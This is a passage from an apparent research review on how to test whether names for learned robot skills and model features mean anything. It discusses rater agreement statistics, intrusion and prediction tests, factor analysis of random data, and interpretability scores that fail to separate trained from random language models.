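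Lu and Pan conclude that the time divisions are more reliable than the arm labels, and the acceptance rates support this. But the last column of the table makes the result for the time divisions look weaker. If the reviewers had answered "Fair" at random, at the same overall rate, all three would have accepted about 72% of the time divisions, close to the actual 73.5%. For the arm labels, chance would give about 48%, well below the actual 56.7%. A version of kappa for three or more raters is roughly 0.07 for the time divisions and 0.24 for the arm labels.

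So although reviewers accepted most of the time divisions, they hardly agreed about which ones were bad. The cuts may still have been good. If nearly all of them were, the few "Not fair" answers could be slips or matters of taste, and kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree if one answer dominates. AC1, a similar statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, is about 0.8 for the same answers. But the counts give little evidence that the reviewers could tell a good set of cuts from a bad one, because people who call almost any reasonable-looking division fair would have produced similar numbers. The reviewers rated no arbitrary boundaries, so nobody knows whether cuts every three seconds would have scored 40% or 85%.

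Acceptance also varied with the reviewers' annotation experience. The three reviewers with some experience accepted 86.3% of the time divisions and 77.7% of the labels, while the six without any accepted 92.5% and 82.4%. Lu and Pan think the experienced reviewers looked more closely. That is plausible, but with only three people in the group, one strict reviewer could account for much of the difference.

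### When the label comes first

The reviewers in Lu and Pan could read the label while they watched the video, which may have caused anchoring, where a first suggestion biases later judgements towards it. Someone who reads "reach for the cup" will probably check whether there is a cup and whether the arm moves towards it. If both are true, they accept the label and may never consider that the arm was pushing the saucer aside. In free naming, they would have had to choose between those readings.

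Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, can also bias ratings. Zhang and colleagues used only statements where agreement favoured the method. Giving half the raters a reversed statement, such as "These clips show several different skills", would reveal some of this tendency.

Labels could even make cuts look better, since a boundary seems justified when the segments on either side are labelled "approach" and "grasp". Some evidence suggests this effect was limited. For folding clothes, Lu and Pan's reviewers accepted 96.2% of the time divisions but only 66.0% of the labels, so they were able to reject a label and still accept the cut. Neither Lu and Pan nor Zhang and colleagues measured the effect directly by showing the same clips with and without labels.

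A precaution that takes less work is to mix in labels that raters should reject. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does this for written tasks. A language model listed the skills needed for each of 50 tasks, and the researchers mixed its 196 suggestions with 165 distractors, which were skills listed for other tasks in the same field. Two annotators, who did not know which were which, picked the skills they considered necessary. On average, they accepted 92.6% of the model's suggestions and 5.2% of the distractors.

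The second figure makes the first much more convincing because it shows that the annotators weren't saying yes to everything. The distractors also make kappa more informative. The annotators agreed on 89.5% of the options and said yes to about half of them, so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa was 0.79. If both had said yes 90% of the time, the same agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.42.

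These distractors may have been fairly easy to reject, though, because they came from different tasks. A harder test for robot clips would offer nearly correct labels, such as "holding the cup" for a clip of the robot carrying it.

### Broad names and narrow names

People agree more easily on broad names than on narrow ones. Two studies from 2026 measure agreement on the behaviour of software agents, language models that carry out tasks such as fixing bugs or planning trips. The records are mostly text, so the results may not carry over to movement, but the measurements are more thorough than any available for robot skills.

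Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a list of names for what agents do. Its 10 broad actions, such as planning and retrieval, divide into 46 sub-actions and then 120 narrower categories. Two authors discussed 30 practice sentences to clear up ambiguous definitions, then separately labelled 20 new ones. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the sub-actions. The paper gives no figure for the 120 narrowest categories, where agreement would presumably be lower.

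Both values are high, but the test was small and its conditions favoured agreement. It used 20 sentences, so each disagreement lowers agreement by five percentage points, and the two people had helped to write the definitions. The sentences also came from research papers that describe agents, so another researcher had already put the behaviour into words. Someone who watches an unlabelled clip also has to put the behaviour into words themselves.

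Gao and colleagues found that researchers often use "learning" and "reflecting" interchangeably. They kept the two as separate actions to preserve a subtle difference, although merging them could only have raised the raw agreement.

Very broad names would bring agreement close to 100%. For example, everyone could agree that each clip in the tea recording shows "doing something in the kitchen". Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *AGENTHABIT* that one can learn little about differences in behaviour from agreement on their labels if nearly every item gets the same label. They therefore report a scaled entropy, which is higher when the labels are used more evenly.

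Song and colleagues compared three ways of describing agents. Their own, called HABIT, has 23 questions with a few possible answers each. One question is whether the agent asks the user anything before its first answer, after it, both or never. The others were a standard list of ten human values and the 46 sub-actions of Gao and colleagues. Three AI models labelled 408 recordings of agents at work, three times each. The last column of the table shows how often a simple classifier, given only the labels, correctly identified which of two agents had produced a recording. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

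| Labels | Agreement between AI judges (AC1) | Agreement of a judge with itself (AC1) | Evenness of labels | Correct agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HABIT | 0.718 | 0.851 | 0.653 | 92.2% |
| Ten human values | 0.383 | 0.650 | 0.491 | 72.8% |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.755 | 0.830 | 0.387 | 87.2% |

Judges agreed most on the sub-actions, which also have the least evenly distributed labels. The summary records only whether each sub-action occurred, and judges can easily agree on "no" for something that agents seldom do. AC1 also tends to be high when one answer dominates, as it was for Lu and Pan's cuts. Still, the sub-actions identified the right agent 87.2% of the time, so labels with low entropy can be useful. Researchers who test skill names could run a similar check by asking whether someone given only the names can work out which skill each clip came from.

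### AI models as labelers

In these studies, AI models do much of the naming, and researchers then check a sample against people's judgements. *PAIR* (2026) used a language model to label requests to household robots with the skills they call for. Three authors separately labelled 100 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.856 between the model and the authors' majority vote, and averaged 0.791 between pairs of authors.

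The comparison is uneven, because a majority vote of three people cancels out some of their individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than any one of them. It therefore does not show that the model labels better than a person. A fairer test would compare the model with each author separately, or each author with the majority of the other two plus the model.

Song and colleagues used a similar check to choose an AI judge. Three people labelled 17 recordings on all 23 questions, and the best of four AI models matched their majority answer 83.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. Kappa is normally well below raw agreement. For the two to be this close, chance agreement must have been only about 4%, which is implausibly low for questions with four or five possible answers. Presumably the calculation pooled the answers to all 23 questions, as if a judge might answer one question with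 a label that belongs to another. If chance agreement within a question were 40%, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.73, which is still good but falls in a lower band on the Landis and Koch scale.

Gao and colleagues found slightly lower agreement when they replaced one of the two people with an AI model. Kappa between the model and the main human labeler was 0.74 for the broad actions, compared with 0.87 between the two people. For the sub-actions, it was 0.71, compared with 0.72 between the two people. With 20 sentences, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

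An AI labeler can also label the same recording differently from one run to the next. Lu and Pan ran GPT-5.5 three times on the same pieces of five recordings, with identical images and instructions. It gave the same answer all three times about whether each hand was holding something and what it held. For the left arm, it named the same object in 90.0% of the pieces but the same verb in only 63.0%. Many of the differences were probably synonyms, since a later step in the method counts "reach", "hover", "extend" and "move to" all as "approach". Reviewers saw the descriptions only after that step, so a label could look consistent to them even if the model had used several different verbs.

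## Testing whether people can predict a skill or pick out what does not belong

Ratings have no correct answer, so a high acceptance rate may only mean that the reviewers were generous. If people instead predict what a skill does, or sort clips by skill, the researcher can mark their answers and compare their scores with chance. People should score near chance on a skill whose clips have nothing in common, however generous they are.

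Researchers can check people's predictions of a robot's next move against what the robot did, but they score clip sorting against the algorithm's grouping. A viewer who gets the sorting wrong may therefore have grouped the clips more sensibly than the algorithm did.

### Predicting, matching and finding the odd one out

In forward simulation, asking people for the next action tests whether they understand the option's policy, and asking how an unfinished clip ends tests whether they understand the option's termination condition. They can predict the action correctly and still be wrong about the ending, as in the three-second "filling the kettle" example.

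With four equally common actions, guessing is right 25% of the time, but if the arm moves forward in 70% of clips, anyone who always answers "forward" scores 70%. People can also predict a lot from the scene alone, because a hand moving toward a cup usually reaches it. The fairest comparison is therefore with people who see the same unfinished clips but not the skill's name or examples of it. If they score 60% and people who know the skill score 65%, knowing the skill has added five percentage points.

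In a matching test, people see examples of each skill and then decide which skill a new clip shows. With eight equally common skills, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong answers show which skills people confuse. In Minecraft, for example, viewers would presumably mix up walking towards wood and walking towards stone.

In an intrusion test with k clips from one skill and one intruder, a person guessing at random has a 1/(k + 1) chance of picking the intruder. If 15 people guess at random on one set of five clips, including the intruder, at least six will pick it about 6% of the time, and at least seven about 2% of the time. Researchers need several sets per skill, because the intruder in any one set may happen to be easy to spot.

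### Intruders among words

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised the intrusion test in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) to check the themes that topic models find in collections of documents. Most papers on topic models had printed a few sample topics or simply asserted that the topics were meaningful, and work on learned skills has much the same problem.

Each question showed a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't reject it just for being rare. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people readily pick "apple". Eight online workers answered each question, and a topic's score was the share who found the intruder.

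Chang and colleagues compared three models on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia. The one that was usually best at predicting the words of unseen documents did worst in the tests with people. The differences in fit were small, and they suggest that the test may have been harder for this model, which allows topics to be related, because some intruders may have come from a closely related topic. Still, a better statistical fit didn't guarantee more recognisable topics. The same could easily happen with skills, because a model can reproduce demonstrations accurately from pieces that viewers can't tell apart.

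Wrong answers also help show what is wrong with a group. In one topic about politics, seven of the eight people wrongly picked "taxis", a word the model had placed there. When nearly everyone picks the same wrong item, that item is out of place, but scattered wrong answers mean that the group as a whole makes little sense to people.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers on newer topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, but none had tested this systematically with people. The researchers ran both a rating task and an intrusion task on topics from three models. One of the newer models scored clearly higher than the other two on an automatic measure based on how often words occur near each other. It also did better in the intrusion task, but people gave higher ratings to an older model.

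The two tasks sometimes gave opposite results for a single topic:

| Some of the topic's words | Average rating (1 to 3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, board_of_directors | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, broker | 2.00 | 23% |
| inc, otc, qtr, nyse | 1.60 | 77% |

People did little better than chance (17%) on the top two topics, which come from death notices and property listings, although both topics make sense. "Board_of_directors" belongs in the death notices but probably looked like the intruder. The financial abbreviations in the last row got a poor rating, yet most people found the intruder, perhaps because an ordinary word stands out among abbreviations. A sensible skill could likewise fail an intrusion test because one of its clips looks unusual, and an arbitrary skill could pass because all its clips show the same kitchen.

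Hoyle and colleagues calculated that researchers need at least 15 people per topic to compare models reliably, so the eight used in 2009 were too few. They also asked participants whether they knew the words. When the researchers excluded answers from those who didn't, the scores of the model with the most obscure topics rose substantially. Studies that show surgical clips to the public would need a similar question.

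Intrusion tests mainly show whether a group is coherent, but two coherent groups can be practically the same. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, therefore added a word-mixing test, in which people see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. Ten philosophy students, five for each test, judged topics from philosophy of science journals. The model that scored lowest on intrusion, at 69%, scored highest on mixing, so the two tests seem to measure different things.

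The students agreed much less about mixing (kappa 0.27) than about intrusion (0.69). The researchers had deliberately mixed the most similar topics, which made the decision hard. People also had slightly more trouble with intruders close in meaning to the topic, so an intrusion score depends partly on how the researcher picks the intruder.

All of these tests can be adapted naturally to clips. The table includes topic intrusion, which Chang and colleagues used to check whether a model had assigned suitable topics to a document.

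| Test | With words | With clips | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | Five words from one topic, one from another | Five clips of one skill, one of another | 1 in 6 |
| Topic intrusion | A document with three of its topics and one other | A demonstration with three skills found in it and one other | 1 in 4 |
| Word mixing | Eight words from one topic or two | Eight clips from one skill or two | 1 in 2 |

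The clip version of topic intrusion would test part of the learned hierarchy, because people would judge which skills make up a whole demonstration. The mixing test would reveal when an algorithm had split one action into two skills.

Intruder tests need more care with clips than with words, because clips also show the background. If all the clips of a skill come from one recording and the intruder comes from another, viewers can spot the intruder by a detail unrelated to the skill, such as the colour of a mug. Researchers can avoid this by taking every clip from a different recording and choosing an intruder that matches the others in length and in the object handled.

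### Ten people, then twenty

Deshmukh and colleagues developed a method that traces an agent's decision to a cluster of the recordings it learned from. To compare this with human understanding, they gave ten people who knew the grid world a task similar to a matching test. Participants saw the agent's position, its next move and four recordings: two from the cluster the method had picked, one from a different cluster and one random. They chose the recording that best explained the move and, in a separate task, all the recordings that helped to explain it.

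In the first task, participants chose one of the method's two recordings an average of 70% of the time over three rounds. Since two of the four recordings counted as right, guessing would have scored 50%. If all ten participants answered in each round, 70% is 21 answers out of 30, and guessing would get at least 21 right about 2% of the time.

Much of the result seems to come from one recording. On average, nine of the ten people picked it as relevant, but they often considered the method's other recording no better than a random one. A recording that happens to pass through the agent's square could raise the score this way even if nobody recognised the cluster.

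Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who had been unable to find several of the named clusters, repeated the study with 20 people and two positions in the grid. Of the 40 answers to the first question, 29 (72.5%) were one of the two attributed recordings. Guessing would do at least that well only about 0.3% of the time, so people very probably did better than chance on these questions.

How much better is less clear, because the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 57% to 84%, even if the 40 answers are independent. The interval also applies only to these two positions. Testing another hundred people on them would narrow it, but would not show how well people do on the rest of the grid, where the decisions may be harder to explain.

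People identified all the attributed recordings in about 63% of cases. A random choice of one or more of the four recordings would match the exact set about 7% of the time, since there are 15 possible choices. But if people could also tick a wrong recording and still count as correct, ticking all four would always succeed. The random recording also adds some noise, because it came from the whole collection and could have belonged to the right cluster by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concluded that they didn't have enough evidence to support the original claim.

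The two teams also interpreted wrong answers differently. Deshmukh and colleagues described the results as good alignment between people and the method, then took the 30% of wrong answers as a sign that people need such a method. Almost any score would have favoured the method under this interpretation, because wrong answers were also treated as support for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the claim that people can correctly identify the recordings behind a decision, so a wrong answer counted against it. Even then, a wrong answer could mean that the person misunderstood the agent or that the method picked the wrong cluster.

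### Predicting an agent's next action

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) ran a forward simulation test with 147 online participants. One agent chose treatments in an HIV simulator, and another moved around a grid of coloured tiles. Each participant saw a summary of one agent, with example situations and the action it took in each, and then predicted its action in nine new situations. The researchers chose the new situations so that the agent took each action about equally often, which prevented participants from doing well by always giving the same answer.

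They also compared two ways of choosing the examples. One assumes that people copy what the agent did in similar situations. The other assumes that people first work out what the agent is rewarded for.

| Task | Examples suited to copying | Examples suited to inferring rewards | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

People got three or four out of nine predictions right, when guessing would give about two. They had learned something, but much less than the researchers' computer models, which got 67% to 100% right when the examples suited their method.

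In the HIV task, the choice of examples made a difference of 12 percentage points, although the agent was the same. A low score for a learned skill could likewise result from the researcher's choice of clips rather than from the skill itself.

In the grid, the participants' own reasoning made a larger difference. Those who described working out the agent's goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described copying. These groups had only 20 and 11 people, and participants were not assigned a strategy, so the first group may have been better at the task anyway. Some participants also wrongly inferred that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by tile colour.

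Every participant saw a summary, so Lage and colleagues could compare participants' results with guessing but not with the results of people who had seen no examples. They did disguise the names of the disease and the medicines, which should have limited participants' use of outside knowledge.

### AI models as stand-ins for people

Because human participants are expensive, some researchers now ask language models to make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that these models can predict a system well without any explanation of it.

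They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. The classifier had been wrong on half of the test items. A language model that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct profession would therefore score 50%. When the researchers provided only a description of the task and the names of the classes, scores still exceeded 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, a language model has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since

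0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

It can presumably do this because both systems find the same items confusing.

Explanations added little for three of the four language models, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. The content of the explanations also seemed to matter surprisingly little. Two methods both scored 71.2% on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, although one described the class "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" and the other used "scholarship" and "professor".

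Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" makes a language model learn from the examples and explanations, but it also rewards explanations that reveal what the labels stand for. The highest-scoring explanation named the original class without explaining how the classifier makes its decisions.

These experiments used text, but similar shortcuts are likely with clips. An AI model given a clip of a kettle under a tap can predict running water without any information about the skill. If the skills are numbered and the model also gets a name such as "pouring", it can match clips to the name without using the examples. Human viewers can take the same shortcuts.

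Poché and colleagues recommend using more items that the classifier gets wrong and including, as a baseline, an explanation that only leaks the labels. For skills, the equivalent of a classifier's mistake would be surprising behaviour, such as a robot that picks up the kettle and puts it straight back down. Someone who predicts this has learned about the robot, because general knowledge of kitchens would not be enough. Shuffling the names among the skills would also show whether the names help people predict.

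### Learning by practising the skills

A more practical test is whether people get better at a task by practising the discovered skills. Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022), in *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, tried this with parking a simulated car, using an awkward joystick, and writing Balinese characters with a mouse or trackpad. An algorithm called CompILE first cut expert demonstrations into skills. Online participants, up to 25 in each group, then practised in one of three ways, for about the same length of time:

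- The skills group practised the three most common skills.
- The equal-pieces group practised three pieces from demonstrations cut into equal lengths.
- The full-demonstration group practised three demonstrations from start to finish.

The researchers measured how much each person's score rose between a pre-test and a final test. In both tasks, the skills group improved significantly more than the full-demonstration group, and the paper reports an advantage of around 40%.

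The equal-pieces group is the more useful comparison, because it separates the benefit of CompILE's cuts from the benefit of practising anything short. In parking, this group improved significantly less than the skills group, but in writing the two groups did not differ significantly. CompILE's cuts therefore seem to have mattered for parking, while much of the benefit in writing may have come from practising short pieces. The skills did have an advantage, because the researchers had chosen CompILE's settings partly with teaching in mind, removing very short skills and favouring variety.

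They also built drills that combined skills and targeted each learner's weaknesses. The paper reports a further improvement of up to 25%, but the difference from practising separate skills fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06 for writing and 0.09 for parking). Randomly chosen drills were no better than practising separate skills.

In parking, learners who practised separate skills rated their sessions as significantly more helpful than learners with individual drills did, although the drills produced a larger average improvement. The drills often involved reversing, which may have frustrated learners. But learners who had done the drills later tried to reverse into the space 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and the expert also reversed in those situations.

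Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether people could have chosen the skills themselves. Three experts marked skill boundaries in ten parking recordings, which included repeats of the same three demonstrations. Two placed the boundaries very differently when they saw the same demonstration again, and sometimes marked a different number of skills. The third was more consistent, and CompILE's boundaries were close to that expert's. Researchers should therefore check whether each expert agrees with their own earlier marks before treating that expert's boundaries as correct.

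### Predictable movements without a subgoal

People learned to park from skills that no human demonstrator had intended. The expert driver was a program trained to earn reward for getting close to the right position, and the study does not show that it treated each segment as a separate subgoal. In the writing task, one learner wanted to know which characters they had been tracing and what they meant, so people can evidently practise a movement without knowing what it is for.

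Repeated patterns of speed raise the same problem for prediction tests. A hand reaching for an object normally speeds up, then slows down before contact. Suppose an algorithm treats the slowing down as a skill. After a few examples, viewers could predict that the hand will keep slowing until it stops, match new clips to the skill, and pick out an intruder clip in which the hand speeds up. They might score close to 100% on all three tests, even though slowing down was not the tea-maker's subgoal. The hand slows at the tap in much the same way whether the person means to fill the kettle or rinse a cup.

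When Abdel Sadek and colleagues clustered 60 recordings from the grid world, those in each cluster all had the same length, but this pattern disappeared with 250 recordings. In the smaller collection, a viewer could have found many intruders just by counting steps, without noticing where the agent was going.

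## How readily people find meaning in arbitrary segments and random data

Being easy to name or often accepted would be weak evidence for a learned skill if arbitrary material were just as easy to name and accepted just as often. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1960s with a statistical method that, like skill discovery, produces groups without names.

### Nine factors from random numbers

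Researchers use factor analysis to find measurements that rise and fall together and try to explain them with a smaller number of unseen variables, called factors. They then name each factor by looking at its loadings, numbers that show how strongly each measurement is related to it.

Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, ran a factor analysis on random numbers from a published table. They at first presented the numbers as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits, whose names were arbitrary. Following common practice, they obtained nine factors, which accounted for 71% of the variance. They found the factors easy to name and could think of earlier studies that supported them.

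Five of the nine factors give an idea of how the naming worked:

| Name | Traits and loadings |
|---|---|
| Fascism | Sensitive (−0.72), democratic (−0.72), responsible (0.69) |
| Social distance | Formal (0.84), fair (−0.65), humble (−0.54) |
| Docility | Patient (0.69), shallow (0.59), aggressive (−0.53) |
| Social leadership | Warm (0.72), active (0.71), enthusiastic (0.64), ambitious (0.55) |
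| Kindness | Kind (0.82) |

The factor name "social leadership" could pass for a real finding. "Fascism" suits the traits "insensitive" and "undemocratic", though "responsible" is an odd fit. "Kindness" is one of three factors with only a single trait, so its name repeats that trait. The factors are also easier to name because the traits are ordinary words, and almost any handful of them will suggest a kind of person. Clips of a robot in a kitchen are easier to name for a similar reason.

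The 71% is less impressive than it sounds. Each of the 20 traits contributes an equal share of the variance, so any nine of them would account for 45% without any analysis. The method raised this to 71% by finding combinations of traits that happened to correlate in this dataset.

Armstrong and Soelberg named the factors themselves, knowing that the data were random and wanting to make a point. They did not ask whether other people would choose the same names, and ten people shown the "Fascism" traits might well have given ten different names. So the example shows that random results can be easy to name, but not that people would agree on the names.

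To see whether their example was typical, Armstrong and Soelberg examined 46 published studies from six journals. Thirty gave no measure of reliability (whether the same factors would appear again), and 21 of those gave no measure of validity either. The survey left out studies that replicated earlier factors, so it probably makes the field look a little worse than it was. Armstrong and Soelberg thought several of the published results were no more impressive than their own results from random data.

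They suggested three remedies:

- Split the data at random into two or more parts, analyse each part separately and compare the factors.
- Before the analysis, write down how many factors to expect and which measurements should go together.
- Run the same analysis many times on random data of the same size, and check whether the real data give clearly better results.

### When there is something to find

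A year earlier, one of the two researchers had argued in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) that factor analysis can also miss structure that is there. In the paper's example, a fictional researcher called Tom Swift measures 63 metal boxes in 11 ways. All the measurements follow from five: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Volume, for example, is thickness times width times length.

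Swift's analysis gives three factors, which account for 90.7% of the variance. He calls them compactness, intensity and shortness. When he adds nine more measurements, such as hardness and melting point, he gets five factors, including "impressiveness" and "transference". He names every factor, with some difficulty, but few of the names describe what distinguishes the boxes.

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blamed Swift's choices rather than factor analysis itself. Swift used a crude rule to decide how many factors to keep, dropping any that accounted for less variance than a single measurement. He also forced the factors to be uncorrelated, although thicker boxes in the example tend to be wider. The original data were unavailable, so Preacher and MacCallum used a reconstruction and checked that Swift's choices still gave nearly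 the same three factors.

They then made better choices. They used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor from random data, and it suggested four factors. Once they allowed the factors to be correlated, three clearly matched thickness, width and length, and the fourth combined density with cost. Adding a fifth factor did not separate density from cost, probably because the 11 measurements included little information about cost.

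This is a good reply to the 1967 example. A method can recover much of the true structure if that structure exists and the researcher chooses well. The random ratings are still meaningless, but parallel analysis would probably have shown that they were random, since their factors should look no better than factors from other random numbers.

The reply does not resolve one of Armstrong's concerns. He had tried four factors and found that they corresponded roughly to thickness, width, length and "intensity". He considered this solution reasonable, but only because he already knew the answer, and Swift would have had no particular reason to prefer it. Preacher and MacCallum also let ease of interpretation help decide the number of factors. This is a sensible way to choose between close alternatives, but a researcher who does it can't then cite the easy interpretation as independent evidence.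 The same applies to Zhang and colleagues, who chose eight video-game clusters this way.

### A triangle that seems to be a bully

Films of moving shapes are more like demonstrations than tables of ratings are. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed students a short film, twice, in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked one group of 34 women to "write down what happened in the picture". According to the web page *heider and simmel*, all but one of the women described living beings, and 19 told a connected story. In one story, two men fought over a girl.

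Because the instructions hadn't mentioned people, this is strong evidence that people readily describe movement in terms of aims. The main experiment, with another 36 women, is weaker evidence because Heider and Simmel told this group to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, then asked questions such as what kind of person the big triangle was.

The answers show how far people agreed on each shape's character. According to *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a university class page, 97% of the 1944 descriptions made the big triangle aggressive or a bully. People were more divided on the little triangle, which 47% called something like heroic and 36% something like sly. Seventy-five percent described the circle as timid or frightened, and 61% explicitly called it female.

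Heider and Simmel planned how the shapes in their film moved, so a viewer who saw a fight may have understood quite well what they had in mind. Agreement among viewers could therefore come partly from the film-makers' real intentions. People still refer to the film as proof that viewers see purpose everywhere, and *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) describes observers as "almost inevitably" interpreting its shapes as agents with intentions. To find out whether people see purpose in any movement, researchers need films that nobody has planned as a story.

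### Triangles that move at random

In *Movement and Mind* (Castelli, Happé and colleagues, 2000), six adults in a brain scanner watched silent animations of two triangles and described what was happening. Some animations showed one triangle trying to influence what the other thought or felt, for instance by coaxing or tricking it. Others showed simpler aims, such as chasing or fighting. In the random animations, the triangles drifted or bounced around without responding to each other.

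The researchers scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles. Scores were highest for coaxing and tricking, lower for the simpler aims and lowest for random movement. So people see more purpose in some movements than in others, even when the shapes are the same.

*Developing the Frith-Happé Animations* (White et al., 2011) later turned these animations into a multiple-choice test. Viewers say whether the triangles are not interacting, interacting physically or interacting mentally. Each animation has a known correct answer, so the test can detect when a viewer sees a plot in random movement, which an ordinary acceptance rate can't.

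Viewers could still describe the random animations, for example as "Two triangles are floating about", but the sort of description they gave changed. The scores would carry over well to robot clips, because they would separate "moving the arm forward" from "going for the cup". Counting only whether a clip gets a name would miss this difference.

In *Using movement and intentions to understand simple events*, viewers divided even random movement into units, apparently by relying more on the motion itself.

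The randomly moving triangles in the animations never have an aim, but a person demonstrating how to make tea nearly always has one, wherever a researcher cuts the recording. People could therefore give low intention ratings to random movement and still give high ratings to randomly cut segments of a demonstration.

### Stills from between the breakpoints

Newtson and Engquist (1976) came closer to the question of where to cut behavior into segments in *The Perceptual Organization of Ongoing Behavior*. They located the breakpoints in films of everyday activity, the moments when viewers judged that one action had ended and another had begun, and compared them with the moments in between.

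Viewers were more likely to notice that the researchers had removed a few frames when the gap fell at a breakpoint. They also understood an activity better from a series of stills taken at breakpoints than from stills taken between them, and later recognised the breakpoint stills better. These results suggest that some moments convey more of an activity's meaning than others. If people could make sense of any piece of behaviour equally well, it should not have mattered where the stills came from.

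This is probably the best reason to expect arbitrary cuts to do worse than good ones. But the breakpoints came from viewers, so the experiments do not show that these breakpoints matched the actor's own subgoals. Stills are also much harder to understand than clips. A still of a hand in mid-air could show someone reaching for a cup or putting it back, while a clip shows which way the hand is moving.

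A clip may also contain a breakpoint even if it doesn't start or end at one. Su and Swallow's viewers marked a change of action about once every 3.3 seconds. About 90% of randomly chosen three-second clips would contain a change if the changes were evenly spaced, and about 59% would if they came at random times. Either way, most random clips would include one of the moments viewers find most informative, so random clips could have a much smaller disadvantage than stills did.

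### A language model with random weights

AI researchers have recently tried something similar to the random ratings, with a language model doing the naming. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that rewrites these lists in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features, like learned skills, have no names at first.

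To name a feature in a language model, another language model reads passages where the feature is active and describes what they have in common. A language model then does forward simulation in place of a person, using the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies of the models with random numbers in place of the learned parameters. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

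In the larger models, average scores were similar for the trained and random versions. In the largest model, sixteen features from the trained version scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and examples from a random version included scores from 0.62 to 0.97. The researchers also fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word. Sixteen features from this version scored between 0.39 and 0.57, so their descriptions were useless for prediction.

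The naming model still wrote a description for each of those features. One begins "A diverse set of tokens, including nouns, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions" and continues similarly (tokens are words or parts of words). That description scored 0.54 on the prediction test. The model produced descriptions easily, like a person who has agreed to name a clip, and only the prediction test showed that they were uninformative.

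Some descriptions also attribute far too much meaning to a feature. The strongest examples of one feature from a random model all contained "Stark", in names such as Starkville, Tony Stark and a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions. The naming model described the feature as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

A random model can do well because its input is still real text. The same word enters the model as the same list of numbers each time, and the random calculations keep enough of this pattern for a feature to respond to a single word. A description such as "the word 'record'" predicts such a feature very well. The fresh random numbers destroyed this link between word and feature, leaving nothing for a description to predict.

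Another measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of the words that activated each feature, which is low when one or two words account for nearly all the activity. Entropy was generally low in random models but rose in the later layers of trained models, where some features responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions. Such features are better candidates for something the model has learned.

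The researchers conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models. They do not argue that the autoencoders find nothing real. They used one family of models, and the gap between trained and random versions was wider in the small ones. They also cite earlier work in which similar scores did distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones.

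### Partly random and fully random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but left the language model intact. A language model described each feature and then judged whether the feature was active in each of 100 passages, half of which activated it. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90, and a partly random version scored 0.87.

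The version that scored 0.87 could still learn a great deal, however. Each feature began as a random direction and could move only a limited distance from it, but the part of the network that decides when a feature is active learned freely. When the researchers fixed that part at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The descriptions did worse as the features came closer to being arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

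Another test used 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the known features, and the best recovered 43%. As with the boxes, a method could account for most of the variance without finding the right parts.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activity, using two collections of annotated images. One measure, TAPAScore, fell almost to zero for both the untrained autoencoder and the random activity. Another, CKNNA, fell for random activity but was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones, so a researcher who relied on CKNNA alone could have concluded that training made the features worse.

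### Abilities named by a language model

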